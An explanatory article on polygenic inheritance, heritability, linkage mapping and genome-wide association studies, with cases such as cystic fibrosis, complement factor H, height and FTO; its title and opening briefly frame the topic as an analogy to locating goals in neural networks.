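# Polygenic Traits, Pleiotropy and Missing Heritability: How Far Traits, and AI Goals, Can Be Located

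## What does it mean to locate a trait in a genome, and what did geneticists expect to find?

Many human traits, such as height, blood pressure and the risk of schizophrenia, run in families. For most of the twentieth century, geneticists did not know how many places in the DNA were responsible. They now know that most such traits are polygenic, meaning that many variants (places in the genome where people's DNA differs) each have a small effect on them. A single gene or variant also often influences more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The variants that researchers first tied to traits accounted for far less of the inheritance than studies of relatives had led them to expect. This gap is called missing heritability.

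These findings bear on an old hope that one could explain a trait by finding where in the genome it sits and studying what is there. An effect is localized when a small, identifiable part of a system accounts for most of it, and diffuse when no small part does, though the difference is one of degree. Geneticists have been trying to locate effects for longer than AI researchers, who ask whether a neural network's goals, which they infer from its behavior, depend on a small part of the network or on most of it.

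### Genes, variants and loci

The human genome is about three billion letters of DNA, packed into chromosomes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for making a protein. One example is CFTR, a gene on chromosome 7. *A review of cystic fibrosis* describes its protein as a chain of 1,480 amino acids that forms a channel for chloride ions in the membranes of certain cells. The different versions of a gene are called alleles. Everyone has two copies of CFTR, one from each parent. A person with one damaged allele is called a carrier and stays healthy. Two damaged alleles cause cystic fibrosis, a disease in which chronic infection gradually destroys the lungs.

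The most common damaging variant in CFTR deletes three letters, which removes one amino acid from the protein. About 3 percent of people of European ancestry carry it, according to *A Rapid Molecular Approach for Chromosomal Phasing*. Another damaging variant changes a single letter from G to A. A one-letter variant like this is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP.

CFTR is about 189,000 letters long, but only about 4,400 of them are coding DNA, which spells out the protein's amino acids using three letters for each. The cell leaves most of the rest out of its working copy of the gene. Some of this noncoding DNA, along with some of the DNA around the gene, is regulatory, meaning that it affects how much of the protein a cell makes and in which tissues. A variant in coding DNA can break the channel, while one in regulatory DNA leaves the channel intact but changes how many channels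 there are.

A locus is a position or short stretch on a chromosome. Geneticists can often narrow a trait's location only to a stretch because of linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants that people inherit together. Suppose a harmful T arose many generations ago on a chromosome that had an A 5,000 letters away. Parents pass on DNA in long blocks, so most people who have the T today also have the A, and a researcher who finds the A more often in patients cannot tell from that alone which of the two does the harm. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) gives the typical range of this correlation as 10,000 to 100,000 letters.

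### Heritability

Strictly speaking, locating a trait in a genome means locating the source of differences in that trait. Thousands of genes help to build a lung, but differences in just one of them, CFTR, explain why one child in a family has cystic fibrosis and another does not.

Geneticists therefore need a measure of how much people differ, and they use the variance: take each person's distance from the population average, square it, and average the squares. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, the phenotypic variance of height (the phenotype is the trait as one observes it) is 49 square centimeters. In the simplest account it is the sum of a genetic and an environmental part:

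V_P = V_G + V_E

Part of the genetic variance, V_A, is additive, meaning that each copy of a variant shifts the trait by the same amount whatever else the person carries. The rest comes from effects that depend on one another. In cystic fibrosis, for example, one damaged allele has almost no effect, but two cause the disease. Broad-sense heritability, V_G/V_P, is the share of the trait's variance that is genetic in any way. Narrow-sense heritability, h², is V_A/V_P, the share due to additive effects.

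Breeders care most about narrow-sense heritability (h²), because a parent passes on only one allele at each locus and combinations of alleles break up. *Fisher's infinitesimal model* (Turelli, 2017) gives the rule they use, R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents' average is from the population average and R is how far their offspring's average is from it. With an h² of 0.6, parents who average 10 centimeters above the mean would have children averaging 6 centimeters above it.

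A variant contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to V_A, where *p* is its frequency in the population and *a* is its effect size, the amount by which each copy shifts the trait. A rare variant with a large effect can therefore contribute as much variance as a common one with a modest effect. Risch (2000), in *Searching for genetic determinants in the new millennium*, compares a variant at a frequency of 0.275 percent that moves its carriers by five standard deviations with one at 40 percent that moves them by half a standard deviation per copy. Each accounts for about 12 percent of the variance, but only the first would be easy to see in a family tree.

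Heritability describes differences in one population at one time, partly because the formula includes *p*, the variant's frequency. A variant at a frequency of 50 percent contributes about 25 times as much variance as the same variant at 1 percent, and a variant that everybody carries contributes none. If every child ate the same diet, V_E would shrink and heritability would rise, although nobody's DNA had changed. Visscher, Hill and Wray (2008), in *Heritability in the genomics era*, therefore treat heritability as a parameter of a population. A heritability of 0.40 means that genetic differences account for 40 percent of the variation. Reading it as "genes make up 40 percent of the trait" in each individual is a very common mistake, and it is the first one listed in Groen Kennisnet's *Misconceptions about the heritability*.

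Researchers traditionally estimated heritability from how closely relatives, especially twins, resemble each other, without examining DNA. They couldn't tell from such an estimate how many loci affect a trait, because a heritability of 0.8 could come from one locus or ten thousand.

### How linkage mapping found the cystic fibrosis gene

Linkage mapping uses families to find where a gene lies before anyone knows what the gene does. When the body makes an egg or a sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair swap segments. The swap often separates two spots that are far apart on a chromosome, while close neighbors nearly always stay together. So researchers collect families in which several members have a disease, read a set of markers (variants recognizable in a DNA sample) in everyone, and look for a marker whose alleles pass down the family with the disease. They estimate the distance between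 the marker and the disease gene from how often the two are separated. One centimorgan corresponds to roughly a 1 percent chance of separation per generation. As *Hunting human disease genes* recounts, Sturtevant worked this out in fruit flies about a century ago, but human geneticists lacked enough markers until the 1980s, when they learned to use natural variation in DNA.

Geneticists judge whether a pattern might be due to chance by computing a lod score. This is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more likely the family data are if the marker and disease gene are linked than if they are not. The usual threshold is 3, or odds of 1,000 to 1.

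The search for the cystic fibrosis gene shows the steps. *Cystic fibrosis locus defined by a genetically linked polymorphic DNA marker* (1985) reported a marker about 15 centimorgans from the disease gene, based on 39 families. That narrowed the search to about 1 percent of the genome, which is still some 30 million letters. In *Linkage of DNA markers to cystic fibrosis in 26 families*, Spence, Rosenbloom and colleagues (1986) tested a closer marker and got a lod score of 18.2. The marker and the disease separated in less than 1 percent of transmissions.

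Family studies could not narrow the location much further, so researchers had to search the DNA itself. *Identification of the cystic fibrosis gene: chromosome walking and jumping* (1989) describes the two methods they used. In walking, one uses the end of one cloned fragment of DNA to find the next, overlapping fragment; in jumping, one skips over a long stretch and resumes on the far side. The team covered more than 500,000 letters of chromosome 7 this way and found several sequences that looked like parts of genes, one of which came from the cystic fibrosis gene. A companion paper, *Identification of the cystic fibrosis gene: cloning and characterization of complementary DNA* (1989), showed that the tissues affected by the disease make working copies of the gene, and that patients had the three-letter deletion. Kerem, Rommens and colleagues (1989), in *Identification of the cystic fibrosis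 gene: Genetic analysis*, found that this deletion made up about 70 percent of the disease-causing alleles in patients, and inferred that the rest were many different mutations of the same gene. These are better evidence than a single mutation because, as Risch points out, several separate breaks in one gene, in unrelated families with the same disease, are very hard to explain as coincidence.

This is about as localized as inheritance gets. One gene among many thousands, CFTR, accounts for who has the disease, and researchers found it from its position alone, without knowing what its protein did. Knowing the gene eventually helped in treating the disease. *Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award recognizing transformative treatments* credits the three prizewinners with the first therapies aimed at the underlying defect. But CFTR accounts for who falls ill much better than for how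 ill they become. *Tissue-Specific Regulation of CFTR Gene Expression* counts 2,114 variants in the gene and reports that it is still very difficult to connect a patient's variants with their symptoms.

### Fisher's infinitesimal model

In the early 1900s, the followers of Gregor Mendel, who studied traits that come in distinct kinds, argued with the biometricians, who measured smoothly varying traits such as height and doubted that Mendel's discrete factors could produce them. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that they could if there were enough factors, which gave geneticists an account of diffuse inheritance. If each locus has two alleles, one that adds the same amount to the trait at every locus and one that adds nothing, then one locus gives three classes of people, with zero, one or two copies of the adding allele. With *n* such loci there are 2*n* + 1 classes, so ten loci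 give 21 and a hundred give 201. Environmental differences blur the steps between classes, and the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent contributions tends toward a bell curve, explains the familiar distribution of heights. This is called the infinitesimal model because each locus's share of the variance shrinks toward zero as the number of loci grows. If 1,000 equal loci, each with both alleles equally common, together accounted for half the variance of height, one copy of an adding allele would add about 0.03 standard deviations, or about two millimeters.

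The infinitesimal model predicted resemblance between relatives well, and breeders relied on it for decades. But its success was poor evidence of how many loci affect a trait. In their review of the history in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021) note that fewer than ten loci can give results close to the model's predictions. A geneticist could therefore use Fisher's mathematics and still suspect that a handful of genes accounted for most of a trait's variation.

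### What geneticists expected

Many did suspect it. In their review *Evolutionary quantitative genetics*, Barton and Turelli (1989) wrote that nobody yet knew whether most genetic variation came from 5 to 20 loci or from 100 or more. Success with cystic fibrosis and similar diseases encouraged human geneticists to try the same method on common diseases. During the 1990s they ran linkage screens for schizophrenia, autism, asthma, diabetes, multiple sclerosis and others. Many screens reported significant findings, but according to Risch (2000), none had been convincingly replicated, and independent studies of the same disease tended to point to different chromosomes.

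*A genomic screen of autism* (Risch and colleagues, 1999) is a good example of the evidence at the time. Siblings share, on average, half of their alleles at any locus by descent from their parents, but two siblings with the same disease should share more than half near a gene that contributes to it. Average sharing was 51.6 percent across 97 pairs of siblings who both had autism, and 50.8 percent in pairs where only one did. Sharing was slightly higher across the whole range of loci, rather than much higher at a few. A model with perhaps 15 or more loci fit the data best, and models with 10 or fewer fit worse. Boyle and colleagues recall that 15 was a strikingly high number for 1999, but later studies estimated ten thousand or more causal variants for many traits.

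Risch concluded that the biometricians had been closer to the truth than the Mendelians about most human traits. He observed that geneticists unwilling to accept "infinite" complexity preferred to call the difficult diseases "oligogenic", meaning caused by a manageable few genes. They had some reason to, since experiments on laboratory organisms had found genetic effects of many sizes. But linkage studies in humans could detect only large effects, so their successes were a poor guide to what remained to be found.

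Even the people who saw that linkage was failing overestimated the effects they were after. Risch and Merikangas (1996), in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, proposed to replace linkage with association: test directly whether a particular allele is commoner in the affected than chance would allow. They calculated how many families each method would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a locus, and they held association to a far stricter standard of significance, to allow for a million tests across the genome. For an allele that makes up half the copies in the population, the figures are these:

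| Increase in disease risk per copy | Families needed, linkage | Families needed, association |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 297 | 103 |
| 2-fold | 2,498 | 340 |
| 1.5-fold | 17,997 | 949 |

The linkage families in this comparison have two affected children, and the association families have one. The argument for association was sound, and the field followed it. However, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues describe the effects in the left-hand column as unrealistically high, given later data. Risch and Merikangas called effects of this size modest, but they assumed that each copy multiplies the risk, so a person with two copies would have 2.25 to 16 times the risk of a person with none. The error mattered because the number of families needed rises steeply as effects shrink. Common variants usually turned out to confer a risk closer to 1.1-fold per copy, for which the same formula gives almost 17,000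 families for association, while studies in the 1990s typically had a few hundred.

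## How does a genome-wide association study work, and what did such studies find?

In the 2000s geneticists put Risch and Merikangas's proposal into practice with genome-wide association studies, or GWAS. They collect DNA from many people, read hundreds of thousands of SNPs in each, and test every SNP separately for correlation with a trait. They don't need to know beforehand which genes matter. Such studies weren't feasible in 1996, but within ten years companies were selling chips that could read 500,000 SNPs from one sample, and the international HapMap project had recorded which common SNPs people tend to inherit together.

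A GWAS also narrows down a location much further than linkage mapping. Only a few rounds of segment-swapping between chromosomes separate relatives, so they share very long stretches of DNA. Hundreds or thousands of rounds may separate two unrelated people, so the stretches they share are much shorter. According to the textbook chapter *Association Mapping* (2022), a linkage signal therefore spans at least tens of millions of letters, while an association signal often spans only tens of thousands.

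### Testing one variant at a time

At each SNP, the researcher counts how many copies of one of the two alleles a person has. This number, *x*, is 0, 1 or 2. The researcher then fits a straight line through everyone's data:

y = μ + xβ + ε

Here *y* is the trait, μ is the average for people with no copies, β is the effect size, and ε is everything else that makes people differ. If people with zero, one and two copies average 170.0, 170.3 and 170.6 centimeters, β is 0.3 centimeters. Researchers divide the estimate of β by its standard error (roughly, how far off it is likely to be by chance) and calculate a P-value from the result. The P-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the SNP had no association with the trait. For a disease, researchers use a version of this regression that gives an odds ratio, the factor by which each copy multiplies the odds of being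 ill. They then repeat the analysis for the next SNP.

The biggest risk of error comes from differences in ancestry. In Britain, for example, the frequencies of SNPs near the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, vary from the northwest to the southeast. If people in the northwest were shorter because of their diet, a test that ignored ancestry would link the lactase gene to height. Geneticists guard against this by computing principal components, the main directions in which the DNA of the people in the sample varies. These tend to follow geography. Geneticists include each person's position on the first ten or so in the regression, along with age and sex, so that the test compares people of similar ancestry. This removes most of the problem in principle, but in a large study even a small leftover bias can produce a very low P-value.

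Because of linkage disequilibrium, the chip does not have to include the variant that affects the trait, as long as it includes a close neighbor. Researchers also use the correlations between neighbors to infer SNPs that the chip skipped, by comparing each person's data with a reference set of more fully sequenced genomes. They call this imputation, and a chip of 500,000 SNPs can give them usable data on millions this way.

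### The significance threshold

If a researcher tested a million SNPs that had nothing to do with a trait and accepted every P-value below the customary 0.05, about 50,000 of the SNPs would pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For a million tests this gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million, which is now the standard threshold for a GWAS.

The million was at first a guess, based on Risch and Merikangas's assumption of 100,000 genes with five SNPs in each and two alleles per SNP. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of Significance Thresholds for Genomewide Association Scans*, call these assumptions obsolete but note that the threshold has proved remarkably durable. One reason is that better methods give nearly the same number. Neighboring SNPs are correlated, so testing two of them amounts to fewer than two independent tests. The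 HapMap researchers estimated that 500,000 letters of DNA hold the equivalent of about 150 independent tests, which makes 900,000 for the whole genome.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated the threshold using the DNA data of 2,989 British people who had served as controls in another study. They labeled a random half of them "cases", tested about 359,000 SNPs for association with the label, and recorded the smallest P-values. They repeated this 10,000 times. Because the labels were random, every association was false, so they could see how small a P-value chance alone produces in 5 percent of such studies. They then extrapolated from the SNPs on the chip to the whole genome and arrived at a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

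The appropriate threshold depends on the population and the variants studied. *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies* (2008) estimates a million independent tests in Europeans and two million in Africans, whose blocks of correlated DNA are shorter. Studies of Africans therefore need a stricter threshold, as do studies that include rare variants. MR Dictionary's *Genome-wide significance* calls the cutoff arbitrary, like any other, and treats replication in an independent sample as the main sign that an association is reliable.

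### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. In a GWAS it depends mostly on the number of people and on the share of the trait's variance that the variant explains. With β measured in standard deviations of the trait, the formula given earlier for a variant's contribution to variance becomes

q² = 2p(1 − p)β²

The number of people needed is then approximately

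N = (z₁ + z₂)² / q²

as given in *Population Genomics of Cardiometabolic Traits*. The first term, z₁, is how many standard errors from zero an estimate must lie to pass the threshold, which is 5.45 for 5 × 10⁻⁸. The second, z₂, is a margin for bad luck, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent. The top of the fraction comes to 39.6.

Take an allele with a frequency of 0.5 that adds 0.2 standard deviations per copy. It explains 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 percent of the variance, and 39.6 divided by 0.02 is 1,980 people. An allele with a tenth of that effect explains a hundredth as much variance, because β is squared, and needs a hundred times as many people. The table gives the effects in millimeters as well, for a population in which height has a standard deviation of 7 centimeters:

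| Effect per copy (standard deviations) | Effect on height | Variance explained | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 mm | 2% | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 7 mm | 0.5% | about 8,000 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 mm | 0.02% | about 200,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.14 mm | 0.0002% | about 20 million |

Meeting the strict threshold requires a larger sample. A GWAS course at the University of Helsinki uses the same 0.2 example and shows that a study of 500 people would get a P-value below 0.05 about 90 percent of the time, but below 5 × 10⁻⁸ only 1.3 percent of the time.

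Rare alleles also require larger samples, because few people carry them. One variant in the gene PCSK9 has a strong effect on LDL cholesterol. Its frequency is 4.2 percent in Finland and 1.5 percent in other Europeans, so a study of other Europeans would need about 2.7 times as many people to find it. In studies of disease, statistical power also depends on the balance between sick and healthy people. According to a calculation in the Helsinki course, 30,000 people with migraine and 30,000 without provide slightly more power than half a million people of whom 15,000 have migraine.

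*Polygenic power calculator* models a study's power to detect each variant that affects a polygenic trait, and finds that for most variants this power is close to either zero or one. A study of a given size therefore finds nearly all the variants whose contribution to variance is above a certain threshold, and almost none below it. Larger studies lower the threshold, so if most variants are below it, they will keep finding more.

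### Complement factor H

The first celebrated success, on age-related macular degeneration, used a sample far too small by these standards. The disease destroys the center of the retina and is a major cause of blindness in old people. In *Complement Factor H Polymorphism in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, Klein and colleagues (2005) compared 96 people who had the disease with 50 who did not. They read 116,204 SNPs, of which 103,611 passed quality checks and lay on the 22 non-sex chromosomes, so their Bonferroni threshold was 0.05 divided by 103,611, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

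Two SNPs passed the significance threshold. The chip had given no reading for one of them in 21 of the 146 people, and when the researchers obtained the missing readings by sequencing, the association was no longer significant. The other SNP, which remained significant, lies in the gene for complement factor H (CFH), a protein that restrains a part of the immune system called complement. The odds of having the disease were 7.4 times as high for people with two copies of the risk allele as for people with one or none, though the 95 percent confidence interval was wide (2.9 to 19) because the study had so few participants.

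The SNP lies in noncoding DNA and probably does nothing, so the team sequenced the coding parts of the gene in 96 people. They found a variant that replaces the amino acid tyrosine with histidine at position 402 of the protein. The variant was on 97 percent of the chromosomes that had the highest-risk combination of SNPs. Other evidence also pointed to CFH. Six linkage studies had implicated this region of chromosome 1, and pathologists had found complement proteins in the deposits that form behind the retina in this disease.

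In the same issue of *Science*, *Complement factor H polymorphism and age-related macular degeneration* (2005) reported an association with the same amino acid change in two other samples (P = 4.95 × 10⁻¹⁰). A later paper, *Complement System and Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, also reports a large effect, with risk 2.5 times as high in people with one copy of the variant and 6 times as high in those with two.

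Klein and colleagues succeeded because the risk allele is common and has a large effect, an unusual combination. *Association Mapping* calls this and other GWAS of the time "woefully underpowered", able to detect only major genes and likely to overestimate their effects. In a small sample, a variant passes the threshold only if its estimated effect is large, so it is more likely to pass if chance errors inflate the estimate. Even macular degeneration has many smaller genetic influences, which took much larger samples to find. *A new perspective on AMD pathogenesis* describes a study of 16,144 patients that identified 34 loci, and a later study of 57,290 patients that added 26.

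### Seven diseases in 2007

In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of more than 50 British research groups, published what *Association Mapping* regards as the first truly modern GWAS. The consortium took about 2,000 people with each of seven diseases and compared each group with the same 3,000 controls, using a chip with 500,000 SNPs. It found 24 independent associations:

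| Disease | Associations |
|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 9 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 7 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 3 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 3 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1 |
| Coronary artery disease | 1 |
| Hypertension | 0 |

Almost all of these associations proved genuine, a big change after a decade of unreplicated linkage findings. A few effects were large. In a region of chromosome 6 full of immune genes, one copy of the risk allele multiplied the odds of type 1 diabetes by about 5.5. For most of the other associations, one copy raised the odds by 10 to 55 percent. The consortium had calculated beforehand that it had a 43 percent chance of detecting a variant that raises risk by 30 percent per copy, so it had probably missed more variants of this size than it found.

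The consortium used a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, based on an argument about prior odds that Dudbridge and Gusnanto summarize. Suppose the genome has a million independent regions, and ten of them contain a gene for the disease. The odds that any particular region contains one are then 1 to 100,000. A true association has a 50 percent chance of passing the threshold and a false one has a chance of 5 in 10 million, so a true one is a million times more likely to pass. Multiplying the prior odds by a million gives odds of 10 to 1 that an association that passes is real. The calculation works well enough, but the consortium offered the figure of ten genes only as plausible to within a factor of ten either way, and for most common diseases it was still far too low.

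### The failure of candidate genes

The same reasoning explains what went wrong with candidate-gene studies. When reading DNA was expensive, many researchers tested only one or two variants in a gene whose biology seemed relevant. For depression the favorite was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that takes serotonin back up into nerve cells. It has a common variant, a repeated stretch of regulatory DNA that comes in a short and a long form. A famous report from the early 2000s claimed that stressful events led to depression more often in people with the short form. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 a search for papers on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 results, and almost 200 genes had been tested. Few of the research groups agreed with each other.

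In 2019 geneticists published a test of the 18 genes that had received the most attention in depression research, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. By comparison, a review of 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments found a median sample of 345. The geneticists registered their main analyses in advance. They used several definitions of depression, from a lifetime diagnosis to the severity of current symptoms, and looked both for direct effects and for effects that appear only in people who have been through trauma or poverty. They set a lenient threshold, P < 0.003, to reduce the chance of missing a real effect.

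Of the 16 variants they tested, only one passed the significance threshold, and only for one definition of depression. Its effect was so small that detecting it even at the 0.05 level would take more than 100,000 people. None of the interactions with trauma or poverty passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. One gene, DRD2, showed an association, but in only one of the two main datasets.

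The geneticists used a simulation to test an objection from defenders of candidate genes, who had argued that big studies measure depression too crudely to pick up the effects. Even when a coin toss decided half of the simulated diagnoses, they could still detect effects of the size that a study of 1,000 people can detect. Their real measurements were also good enough to show that childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by about 65 percent.

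Many candidate-gene studies reported positive results, but Dudbridge and Gusnanto point out that a P-value of 0.05 is convincing only if the hypothesis was fairly likely to begin with. In a study with 80 percent power, a true effect is 16 times as likely to pass that threshold as a false one. If the odds were 2 to 1 against the hypothesis beforehand, they are 8 to 1 in favor afterward. But if only one candidate in a thousand is right, there will be about 60 false positives for every true one. Real candidate studies did worse, since their power was far below 80 percent and journals preferred positive results. Thousands of variants each affect depression a little, so a researcher might well pick a gene that does matter and still be unable to measure its effect in a few hundred people.

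This was not true of every disease. The 2007 consortium retested 15 associations that had already replicated well, several of them in immune genes, and found 13 of them again. Candidate studies of depression have also continued. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reviews reports that exercise protects people with certain alleles more than it protects others. It considers the proposed biology plausible but thinks it unlikely that a single SNP has a large, repeatable effect of this kind.

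### Height

Geneticists have taken the method furthest with height, because it is highly heritable and easy to measure. In 2014 an international consortium called GIANT reported 697 loci that together explained 16 percent of the variance in height, as Boyle and colleagues recount. This was far below the heritability estimated from family studies. A later study of up to 700,000 people raised the count to 3,290 associations.

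*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022) combined 281 studies totaling 5.4 million people and reports 12,111 SNPs independently associated with height. A separate sample of 49,160 Estonians was too small to confirm most of these associations individually, but the effects estimated in it had a correlation of 0.93 with the original estimates, which is strong evidence that the associations as a whole are real.

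To measure how much of the variance such SNPs explain, researchers compute a polygenic score for people who were not in the study. They multiply the number of copies a person has of each allele by its estimated effect, add up the results, and see how well the totals match people's heights. With the 12,111 SNPs, the scores accounted for 40 percent of the variance in people of European ancestry, but only about 10 percent in people of mostly African ancestry. Three-quarters of the study's participants were of European descent, and a SNP that predicts a causal variant well in Europeans may predict it poorly in Africans. Differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency account for up to 84 percent of the loss in accuracy, while the effects themselves are quite similar across populations.

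To locate the effects in the genome, the team then marked off 35,000 letters on each side of every associated SNP and merged overlapping pieces. This left 7,209 segments, averaging about 90,000 letters, that cover about 21 percent of the genome. In Europeans, these segments contain essentially all of the variance that common SNPs explain. Segments drawn around randomly chosen SNPs of similar frequency accounted for only about 27 percent of it. The team calls the map saturated because a larger GWAS in Europeans would find more SNPs, but mostly inside the same segments. Increasing the sample from 2.5 to 4 million people had raised the number of SNPs from 7,020 to 9,863 but improved the accuracy of the scores by less than 3 percentage points.

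The 12,111 SNPs cluster near genes in which damaging mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. Twenty-five of them lie within 100,000 letters of one such gene, ACAN. So a GWAS can pick out relevant biology, and for height, data from about 250,000 people were already enough to show the broad categories of relevant genes. But the segments total about 650 million letters, more than 3,000 times the length of the cystic fibrosis gene.

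### How many variants affect a trait?

A count of significant SNPs is a lower limit, since it leaves out every variant whose effect is too small for the study to detect. Estimating the total requires also using the SNPs that did not pass the threshold. Boyle and colleagues did this for height with the GIANT data from 2014. They treated the SNPs as a mixture of two groups, one with no association and one with some association, and looked for the mixture that best reproduced the spread of effects GIANT had measured. They estimated that 62 percent of all common SNPs are associated with height.

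Many of the 62 percent of common SNPs associated with height have no effect on it themselves and are associated only through linkage disequilibrium. To estimate how many do have an effect, Boyle and colleagues sorted the SNPs by how many others each is correlated with. SNPs correlated with more others were more likely to be associated with height, as expected if the association often comes from a correlated SNP. From the steepness of this relationship, they estimated that about 3.8 percent of SNPs are causal.

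A simplified calculation shows how so few causal SNPs can produce so many associated ones. Suppose each SNP has a 3.8 percent chance of being causal, and consider a block of 25 SNPs that people inherit together. The chance that none of them is causal is 0.962^25, or 38 percent. In the other 62 percent of cases, at least one is causal and the whole block shows an association.

Boyle and colleagues estimate that this 3.8 percent amounts to more than 100,000 SNPs with independent effects on height, close to an earlier estimate of 93,000 by a different method. These figures depend on simplifying assumptions about how effects are distributed, so they are more reliable as a guide to the order of magnitude than to the exact count.

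Boyle and colleagues used a more direct check that needs fewer assumptions. For every SNP, they noted which allele appeared to increase height in the GIANT data, then looked at the same allele in a smaller, independent survey of Americans. If a SNP's apparent effect were just noise, that allele would be equally likely to go with lower or greater height in the second sample. The "taller" alleles tended to go with greater height again, even among SNPs with P-values as high as 0.5, far too high to count as significant in an ordinary study. The typical SNP had an effect of 0.14 millimeters, compared with 1.43 millimeters for SNPs that had passed the threshold. A GWAS would need roughly 20 million people to detect a common SNP with an effect of 0.14 millimeters, by the formula above.

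In other traits too, each chromosome tends to contribute to heritability in proportion to its length, as expected if the causal variants were spread fairly evenly. For schizophrenia, Boyle and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that between 71 and 100 percent of million-letter stretches of the genome contain variants that contribute to the risk.

How diffuse a trait looks depends partly on the size of the window. If the 7,209 segments for height were evenly spaced, each of the genome's roughly 3,000 one-megabase windows would have two or more, even though the segments leave 79 percent of the DNA uncovered. The evidence is less consistent at a finer scale. Boyle and colleagues concluded that most windows of 100,000 letters contribute to height, but in the 2022 map, a fifth of the genome accounts for nearly all of the variance from common SNPs. Both can be right if the variants outside that fifth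 are numerous but have such tiny effects that they add almost nothing to the variance. The map is the better guide to where the variance is, because the team measured it directly and with far more data. Either way, the variants that influence height lie in or near thousands of genes, most of which have no obvious connection with growth.

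## Why does finding a locus often fail to identify the gene or the mechanism?

Geneticists can mean three things when they say they have located a trait. They may have found a region of the genome that contains an associated variant. They may know which variant in that region affects the trait. Or they may know which gene the variant acts through, and what that gene does. With cystic fibrosis, researchers learned all three at almost the same time, because the three-letter deletion lies in the coding DNA of the gene it damages. A GWAS provides only the region, and identifying the gene has often taken many more years.

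### From region to variant

The first obstacle is linkage disequilibrium. Let *z* be a SNP's estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a causal variant has a *z* of 10, a neighbor with no effect of its own but a correlation of *r* with the causal variant will have a *z* of about 10*r*. When *r* is close to 1, both will be far past the significance threshold.

Fine-mapping is the statistical attempt to tell them apart. The simplest version assumes that the region has exactly one causal variant and that every variant in it is equally likely to be the one. The odds in favor of one variant over another are then roughly *e* raised to half the difference between their squared *z* values. The table shows the odds in favor of the true causal variant over its neighbor, leaving out chance errors:

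| Squared correlation (*r*²) | Odds when causal *z* = 10 | Odds with ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22,000 to 1 | overwhelming |
| 0.99 | 1.6 to 1 | about 150 to 1 |
| 1 | even | even |

Larger samples help identify the causal variant, except when two variants always occur together. In that case, only data from a population in which they sometimes occur separately, or a laboratory experiment, can show which one is causal. Fine-mapping programs report a probability for each variant, and two perfectly correlated variants get at most 50 percent each if only one is causal. Newer programs such as SuSiE allow for several causal variants in one region.

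Connally and colleagues (2022), in *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function*, used SuSiE to fine-map the associations near 128 genes already known to affect the traits. Near 37 of the genes, they found at least one variant with a probability above 70 percent of being causal.

### From variant to gene

Even a researcher who knows the causal variant may not know which gene it affects. *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues, 2015) cites a count in which 93 percent of the top GWAS hits were noncoding, and 80 percent of the associated loci had no variant that alters a protein. Geneticists can read off which amino acid a coding variant changes, but no equally simple code exists for regulatory DNA.

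Much of that DNA consists of enhancers, stretches where proteins attach and raise the activity of a gene. DNA folds up inside the cell, so an enhancer can touch a gene hundreds of thousands of letters away without affecting the genes in between. Connally and colleagues treat roughly a million letters as the upper limit on this distance, though most enhancers are much closer to their genes. An enhancer may also work only in one type of cell, or only for a few days of development. The gene nearest to a GWAS hit is therefore only a reasonable first guess at which gene the variant affects.

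### FTO and obesity

The strongest common genetic association with obesity lies inside the gene FTO. Having two copies of the risk version raises a person's risk of obesity by about 70 percent, according to UChicago Medicine's *Expression of obesity-associated genes correlate with metabolic and behavioral changes*. After the association was discovered in 2007, many researchers assumed FTO was responsible, partly because mice without the gene were thinner. But those mice had lost muscle as well as fat. In National Geographic's *Obesity Researchers Have Been Looking At The Wrong Gene*, the geneticist Marcelo Nobrega suggests that people saw an anti-obesity effect because they were inclined to look for one.

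The stretch of FTO associated with obesity contains 89 common variants, spread over 47,000 letters of DNA and closely correlated in Europeans. None of them changes a protein. By 2015, different groups had proposed at least four target genes, acting in the brain, the pancreas or white blood cells. One was IRX3, a distant gene on the same chromosome. In 2014, researchers showed that the stretch inside FTO physically touches the start of IRX3. In human brain samples, the obesity variants were associated with the activity of IRX3 but not of FTO, and mice without IRX3 weighed 25 to 30 percent less than normal.

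Claussnitzer and colleagues then tried to trace the whole chain from variant to body fat. Maps of regulatory activity in 127 cell types showed that the stretch contained an unusually long enhancer in the precursors of fat cells. They grew these cells from healthy volunteers who had either two copies of the risk version or none. Of eight genes that the stretch might regulate, IRX3 and its neighbor IRX5, up to 1.2 million letters away, were more active in the cells with the risk version. The difference did not appear in whole fat tissue, where precursor cells are a minority.

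To choose among the 89 variants, the team looked for patterns of protein-binding sites conserved across species. The top candidate was the SNP rs1421085, where the risk allele has a C in place of a T, disrupting the binding site of a protein that normally represses the enhancer. This SNP is perfectly correlated with the one that had shown the strongest association, so fine-mapping in the same populations could not have separated them.

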